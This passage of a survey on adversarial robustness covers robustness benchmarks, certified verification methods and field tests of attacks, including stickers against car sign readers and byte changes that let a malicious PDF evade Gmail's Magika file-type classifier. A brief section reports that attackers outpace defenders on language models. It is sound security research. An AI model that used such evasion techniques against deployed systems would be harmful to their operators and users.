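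On a test set of 10,000 images, the top-ranked classifier mislabels 632 without any attack, and AutoAttack finds changes that make it mislabel another 1,997. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44% robust accuracy and ranks 79th on the same list. A network trained without adversarial examples has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The leaderboard does not include every strong model. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The WideResNets in the title are the convolutional networks that hold most of the top places on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66%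 for the leaderboard's best model.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so readers can't tell how much the training reduced clean accuracy. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The table gives averages in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Ranking | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched design |
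|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The two gaps differ because the best ordinary models use better network designs than most robust ones. For example, a robust WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 92.44%. The best ordinary model of any design has 99.50%, which is 7.06 points higher. Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, only 3.56 points higher than the robust one. The remaining 3.5 points are the difference between the two ordinary models, so adversarial training did not cause them.

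The matched gap is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A company choosing a classifier may care more about the gap to the best ordinary model, since that is the accuracy it would give up.

The matched figures are rough. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one. The gap among exact matches is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact. Even with exact matches, the gap depends on how well the ordinary network was trained. For example, RobustBench's own WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points below Bunzel's reference. Many robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks never saw, which may make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

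The averages also include old and failed defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, and a small network built for provable robustness has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%. On average, they still make almost 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary images as that model.

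On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 91.00% clean accuracy. The average robust model's clean accuracy is 17.88 points below that of the best ordinary model but only 9.48 points below that of the median ordinary model, because ordinary models range from 38.1% to 91.0%. A developer who compares a robust model with a weak ordinary one can therefore make the loss of clean accuracy look small.

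Theorems prove a conflict between clean and robust accuracy only for specially constructed data, and the leaderboard shows no fixed tradeoff between the two. Wu and colleagues' network has clean accuracy 8.6 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, and robust accuracy about 31 points higher. Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from poor settings. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in one network, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

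### Larger models and more data

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 came from larger networks and from images produced by generative models. To predict how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack mixed with some ordinary loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Less realistic synthetic images make E larger. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

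The formula also helped the researchers get higher robust accuracy from the same amount of computation. The previous leading network had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%, while their network had 79 million weights, was trained on more images, and reached 71.59%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

That estimate is a very long extrapolation, since their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations. It is also based only on WideResNets. Wu and colleagues got slightly higher robust accuracy with a transformer trained on 50 million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used 300 million. When Wu and colleagues tripled the training time of a smaller transformer, its robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%, a larger gain than they got from using a network three and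 a half times as large.

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to label the altered images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look so much like another class that most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

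If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The exact share is uncertain because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images. Most of the model's failures were still real errors, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images remained recognisable.

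Larger models and datasets have also improved robustness on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on about a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a single attack step, then switched briefly to full-size images and three steps. The network's robust accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 62.12% for the top ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison. Although they trained it only against ℓ∞ changes, it also beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points against ℓ2 changes and 13 against ℓ1 changes.

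These gains came from scaling up adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The share of correctly classified images that became misclassified once altered fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than models trained on far more images.

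The changes in that study were coloured masks, blur and other corruptions, altered objects, and artistic versions of the same subjects. Zimmerli and colleagues call them attacks, but did not search for the most damaging change to each image. Their results show that larger models are more robust to unusual pictures. They give little reason to expect that an ordinary large model would resist PGD, because resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to a computed change.

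For text, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) tested language models of increasing size on several classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. Attackers who used more computation succeeded more often against models with and without adversarial training, and at every size studied they gained more from extra computation than defenders did. The trends suggest that much larger adversarially trained models could give defenders the advantage, but none of the models tested did.

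### What a benchmark score leaves out

A RobustBench score covers one budget in one distance, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rankings each allow changes that the other does not test. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single colour value, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Changing every value by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget but exceeds the ℓ2 limit by a factor of more than three. *Auto-ART* (2026) re-tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard using ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, and found severe failures that the single score did not show. Some of its ℓ∞ budgets were as high as 0.3, almost ten times what the models were trained for, so failures at those budgets are to be expected.

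The standard budget may also be larger than some attackers could use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors recognise nearly all AutoAttack examples at 8/255, and argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and most detectors with similarly good results have failed against attacks designed to evade them.

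Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Among the models they collected, however, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on blurred or otherwise corrupted images and on photographs from new sources. The robust models' stated probabilities were less reliable, differing from their actual accuracy by 21% on average, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, mostly because the robust models were underconfident. An operator who sends low-confidence cases to staff would have to correct for this, or staff would receive many cases that the model had got right.

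Even a robust classifier may group images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases this conclusion on four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 17 others from RobustBench. A high robustness score is therefore weak evidence that a model will agree with people about inputs unlike those in the test.

Average robust accuracy also doesn't show which inputs fail. If a classifier has ten equally common labels, its robust accuracy could be 80% on nine of them and 17% on the tenth, for an average of 73.7%. If the tenth label were "malware", an attacker trying to evade detection would care only about the 17%. Croce and colleagues found large differences between classes in real models, with especially low robust accuracy for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. The differences generally shrank as average robustness rose, although some training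 methods produced larger differences than others with the same average. RobustBench counts every mistake equally, whether the classifier mistakes a deer for a horse or a truck.

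## Proofs that no attack within a limit can succeed

Proofs can set a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas a figure measured with attacks might still fall by an unknown amount. If someone proves that no change to an input within the budget alters the classifier's label, the classifier has certified robustness on that input, and no future attack within that budget can succeed there. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists.

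The classifier described earlier had a true robust accuracy of 35%, but testing it with an imperfect attack gave 45%. Suppose a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, succeeds on 30 of the 35 robust images. Certified accuracy is then 30%, and the tester knows that the true value lies between 30% and 45%. The remaining 15 images that survived the attack are undecided, because the verifier found no proof for them.

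Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a proof of this kind shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Testers know the correct labels in a test set, so they can leave out stable mistakes. An operator who receives a new image has no correct label to check against, and may get a valid proof that a wrong answer is stable.

### Interval bounds on a small network

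Suppose a network computes the score 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x) from a single number x, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The network gives the correct label when the score is above 0. The original input is 0, and the attacker can change it to any x between −0.6 and 0.6. At least one of the two relu terms is always zero, so the score equals 1 − |x|. Its minimum over this range is 0.4, which means no attack within the limit can succeed.

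A verifier can't usually simplify a network like this. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network one step at a time:

- x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and so does −x.
- relu(x) therefore lies between 0 and 0.6, and so does relu(−x).
- The score is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier can't certify the input, although the input is safe. The first relu term reaches 0.6 only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = −0.6, but the method bounds each term separately and ignores that they can't both reach 0.6 at once. It can certify the input only for budgets below 0.5, while the true limit is 1. In a deeper network, the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the bounds soon become useless unless training has kept the intervals narrow.

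### Lines and cases

A tighter method bounds each relu term with straight lines in x. Between −0.6 and 0.6, relu(x) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.3, which joins its two end points, and relu(−x) never rises above −0.5x + 0.3. When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel and leave 0.6, so the score is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is the true minimum, and the input is certified.

Bounding with lines is not always enough to prove that a score stays positive. For example, the score relu(x) − relu(x − 0.3) + 0.1 has a true minimum of 0.1 over the same range. The line above the second term, 0.25x + 0.15, allows that term to be 0.15 at x = 0, when it is really 0, so the lower bound on the score is −0.05.

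The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both relu terms are zero and the score is exactly 0.1. If x is positive, relu(x) equals x, and the second term has a smaller range, so the line bounding it from above drops to 0.5x. The score is then at least 0.5x + 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, so the input is safe.

In branch and bound, the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is above 0 and splits the others again. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or an adversarial example, so it is a complete verifier. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided ReLU units could produce about a billion. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. An incomplete verifier uses only the bounds and sometimes returns "unknown".

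### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers, which earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

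The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

| Task | Weights in the network | Numbers in the input | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
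| TinyImageNet photographs (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 set has the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allow only one pixel to change, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes a case. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but every pixel can change by up to 1/255, the time limit was 100 seconds, and their attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than relu. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets removed the images that a simple verifier could certify, so the solved shares for those sets are not certified accuracies.

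A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the competition winner reported 123. Hardly any cases in that set have known adversarial examples, so a faulty verifier that declared everything safe would have lost no points there. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are correct, especially as it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks round their calculations. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses the risk of faulty verifiers with a certifier whose own code has been proved correct.

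Computing time remains the main obstacle to certifying a network's accuracy on a whole test set. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks tested on 10,000 images each at a budget of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and verification timed out on 6.58% of the images. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33% of the images, and those 1,433 images alone took more than 16 days of computing. Because the images that timed out might still be robust, the wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

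### Training a network for proofs

Verifiers do badly on networks that nobody trained with verification in mind. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples that an attack happens to find, which is a lower limit on the worst loss. Certified training lowers an upper limit instead, usually the one from interval bounds. Tighter bounds would seem better for this purpose, but they have given worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise. Training on interval bounds alone also costs a lot of clean accuracy. The leading methods therefore mix the two losses:

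(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

As α decreases, clean accuracy rises. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but then collapses because the bounds become too loose to prove robustness.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, added a teacher network to this method. They first trained the teacher adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to match the teacher's outputs even under attack, while keeping its own interval bounds narrow. The table compares the two, with results in per cent and attack budgets measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

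| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Trained for proofs | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | about 0 | 41.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained for proofs | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78 | about 0 | 33.16 |
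| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Trained for proofs | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 |

The zeros for verified accuracy are estimates, based on the first ten images. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each and proved none of them robust. A teacher network's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 could therefore be anything up to 41.99%, while the second network's is between 35.84% and 36.69%. Getting that narrower range meant losing almost 20 percentage points of clean accuracy.

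Another approach is to limit how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L × d. For ℓ2 changes, the label is then safe within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With a Lipschitz constant L of 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.5, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes one run of the network. For an ordinary network, developers can easily compute only a crude upper bound on L, the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would shrink the radius to about 0.0003. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, then train them to produce large gaps between the scores.

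Most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights by removing convolutions and using less computation to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 change smaller than

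R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ is the one from the sphere theorem, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the input only moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. With two labels, the classifier that loses votes fastest as the cloud moves is one with a straight boundary across the direction of movement. Even for that classifier, a change of size d leaves the winning label with a share of

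Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at d = 0.5, to 63% at d = 1.0, and to 50% at d = 1.16. Any other classifier with the same starting share does at least as well. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks far too large for a complete verifier. It is also tight, because for any larger change some classifier with the same vote shares would fail.

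A radius of 1.16 is enough to change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each value can change by only 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three-quarters of a step on a 0–255 brightness scale. The noise added to each copy is far larger, with a typical ℓ2 size of 194.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound that p_A almost certainly exceeds. They set p_B to 1 minus that bound, and the procedure abstained if the bound was not above one half. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

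The sample can be misleadingly favourable. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image, which could mean about ten false certificates over 10,000 images. Sampling also limits the radius that the operator can certify. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* used the same error rate with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.80, and ten times as many copies raise it only to 0.95.

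In everyday use an operator would take far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the winner of the full vote, but can bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain much more often. If an operator delivers mail whenever the filter abstains, a spammer can therefore use this to get more spam through.

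More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, while their clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. Later methods clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these methods still lead on ImageNet, but that its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster with competitive certified accuracy.

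### Guarantees about random changes

Probabilistic robustness, which is easily confused with randomized smoothing, is a weaker property than robustness to every change within a limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it in *PRBench* as the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes to the input. A developer might show that the prediction stays correct under at least 99.9% of the changes within a limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training classifiers to resist most changes instead of all, because this reduces the loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs.

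The argument is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. In the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, random changes of 0.01 per pixel typically moved the score by 0.01, while chosen ones moved it by 1.0. For an image with a score of 0.5, a random change has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of altering the label, but an attacker can alter it with a chosen change of the same size. A classifier can therefore be guaranteed to withstand practically every random change and still have no resistance to a chosen one.

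A randomized smoothing certificate covers every change within the radius, including any the attacker chooses, with a 0.1% chance that the sampling behind it went wrong. Probabilistic robustness instead allows a small share of changes to cause errors, and an attacker can search for those changes.

The figure also depends on how the tester draws the random changes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns a pessimistic distribution of changes instead of assuming one. The resulting estimate of the risk from accidents is more cautious, but it is still an average over changes.

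### Certified and measured figures side by side

In a comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a Lipschitz network, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the benchmark budget of 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 40.39% and its clean accuracy is 54.84%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) confirms that Lipschitz networks lead at this budget. By comparison, the top network on the public leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under attack.

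Even a perfect verifier would close less than one point of this 33-point gap, because the network that Melis and colleagues trained for proofs at this budget was only 36.69% accurate under attack. The designs and training methods that make proofs possible produce less accurate networks. The leaderboard network also had far more training data, and nobody has shown that its true robust accuracy is above 40%.

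Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are closer at smaller perturbation budgets. At 2/255, the network described by Ladner and colleagues has 66.04% certified accuracy and 83.54% clean accuracy, and the best adversarially trained network in the experiments of Melis and colleagues scored 73.62% under AutoAttack. For ℓ2 changes, the best certified accuracy in the paper on the formally verified certifier is 78.1% at a radius of 0.141. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size shifts each color value by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

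### What a guarantee is worth

Supporters of certification cite past defences that were later broken. Hu and colleagues argue that models which pass current tests may later fall to a better attack, and that this risk is unacceptable in driving, medical imaging and malware detection. A correct proof removes this risk because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

Critics reply that the guarantee covers the wrong changes, the same objection Gilmer and colleagues raised against small budgets in general. A certificate for pixel values does not protect against a cropped video or a spam message with extra words. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. They also warn that users may expect more from the word "guaranteed" than the mathematics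 provides, which is itself a security risk.

A guarantee for one standard distance can fail to hold for another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%.

Some researchers are trying to certify more realistic changes. One set of cases in the 2026 competition tests a sentence classifier. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, finding 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the network has only about 4,000 weights, and an attacker's own rewording could land outside the box. Another set covers camera movement, which happens in practice,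 but the movements tested are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Supporters are right that a proof can establish whether an attack within the limit exists, which testing cannot do. But the proof doesn't show whether real attackers stay within that limit, and critics have the better case for the small pixel limits that verifiers can handle today. An intruder at a door with face recognition can put on glasses, which a certificate for pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover.

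## Tests of systems in commercial use

An attack on a commercial product has to work against the whole system, not just the classifier. The manufacturer usually keeps the model secret, so outsiders must prepare the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. A camera on a moving car records a printed sticker from changing distances and in changing light, and may not register a pixel change of 8/255. The classifier may be one of several components, with fixed rules applied before and after it, and some products store earlier outputs. Most of these conditions hinder the attacker, but storing outputs can also make a momentary error last longer.

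### Traffic signs on four cars

Many cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and display them to the driver. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues described stickers that could hide a stop sign from an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. Other groups improved on the idea but worked almost entirely with academic models. Only two groups had tried their attacks on commercial cars, and each tested a single car model.

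For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from leading brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They chose the three published sticker attacks that had worked on detectors other than their original targets: RP2 (the 2018 stickers), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). The attacks' developers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked them on academic models, where success rates were close to or above the published ones.

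The researchers prepared each of the three attacks on two surrogate detectors of different types. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one car does both), so there were five functions to test and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function. For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

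The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The stickers worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and in no run for the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between academic models.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
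| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful stickers worked every time, against the stop-sign display of the same car. The other four stickers failed against that display, and none of the six speed-limit stickers affected the same car's speed-limit display. No other function failed in any of the cars, so the 6.67% average does not describe any of them. The published figures did not predict these results, since the attack with the best record hid no signs and the one with the worst record hid a stop sign in all three trials.

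Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 combinations may succeed more often than they did in the tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

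### Every moment or any moment

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically discards a hidden object within three seconds.

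This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose that the approach to a sign contains m moments, each long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and that an attack works at each moment with probability p. A sticker that hides a stop sign has to work at every moment, because a single glimpse puts the sign in memory. A poster that imitates a stop sign has to work at only one. If the moments are independent,

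P(hiding) = pᵐ and P(inventing) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and inventing 96.9%. Researchers had usually reported the average success over all camera frames, which would be 50% for both attacks. If p varies with distance, the powers become products:

P(hiding) = p₁p₂…pₘ and P(inventing) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

An attack that always works in the second half of the approach and never in the first also has an average success rate of 50%, but it always succeeds at making a nonexistent sign appear and never at hiding a real one.

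Successes at different moments are not independent, since a sticker that works from 20 metres is more likely to work from 18. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, both probabilities would be 50%. Real attacks fall somewhere between independence and this case. But for equal values of p, inventing is never the harder task, because an attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at one.

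The number of moments depends on speed. If a car can recognise a sign from d metres away, travels at v metres per second and needs t seconds to memorise what it sees, then m = d/(vt). With d = 30 and t = 1, m is about 2.2 at 30 mph and 13.4 at 5 mph. A sticker with p = 0.8 would then hide the sign 61% of the time at 30 mph but only 5% of the time at 5 mph. The slow rooftop runs gave the cars many more chances to see the sign than they would have on the road, so the tests may have underestimated the danger for the cars with a memory.

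Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. The table gives these rates in per cent for attackers with full knowledge of an academic detector.

| Attack | Average over frames | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

The RP2 attack almost always worked beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would usually recognise the sign before reaching it. For attacks transferred to six other detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

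SIB's method for inventing signs had looked much weaker than its method for hiding them, because its success rate per frame was only about a third as high when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. When memory is taken into account, it succeeded 87.6% of the time with full knowledge and 64.2% when transferred. These figures come from academic detectors, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the cars. The results make invented signs more urgent to test on a real car than hidden ones.

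Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without a memory also resisted all six attacks, while the stop-sign display that was fooled had one. The cars' detectors must also differ from the surrogates, and from each other, in ways outsiders can't see.

### A file classifier in Gmail

A product with several components also gives an attacker a choice of targets. Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. One stage uses Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an attacker who fools Magika doesn't have to fool the right scanner, because the file never reaches it. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same weights, so anyone could use white-box methods to attack this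 part of the production system.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: the first 512, the last 512 and 512 from the middle. The researchers counted an attack as successful if Magika assigned the wrong type. Their first test did not require the altered file to still open, and changing five bytes was enough for 90% of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. Their second test covered seven common formats and changed only bytes that the format ignores, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was then enough for 90% success, and larger changes succeeded every time.

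Nobody looks at the comments in a malicious file, so a real attacker could change a thousand bytes there as easily as ten. Nasr and colleagues accept this and use the number of changed bytes mainly to compare defences. They checked that the files in their demonstration kept their malicious function, but did not check every file format.

With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent one malicious PDF through Gmail. This was harder than fooling Magika alone. Gmail rejected files whose names marked them as programs, and appeared to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigned it. The researchers therefore had to avoid the file name rules and fool a conventional type checker as well. The message reached their second account, and the file opened on a Linux computer, although other computers might not have identified the right program to open it. The researchers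 had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. Its delivery proves that a route through Gmail existed, but not how often it would work for malware that Gmail's scanners can recognise.

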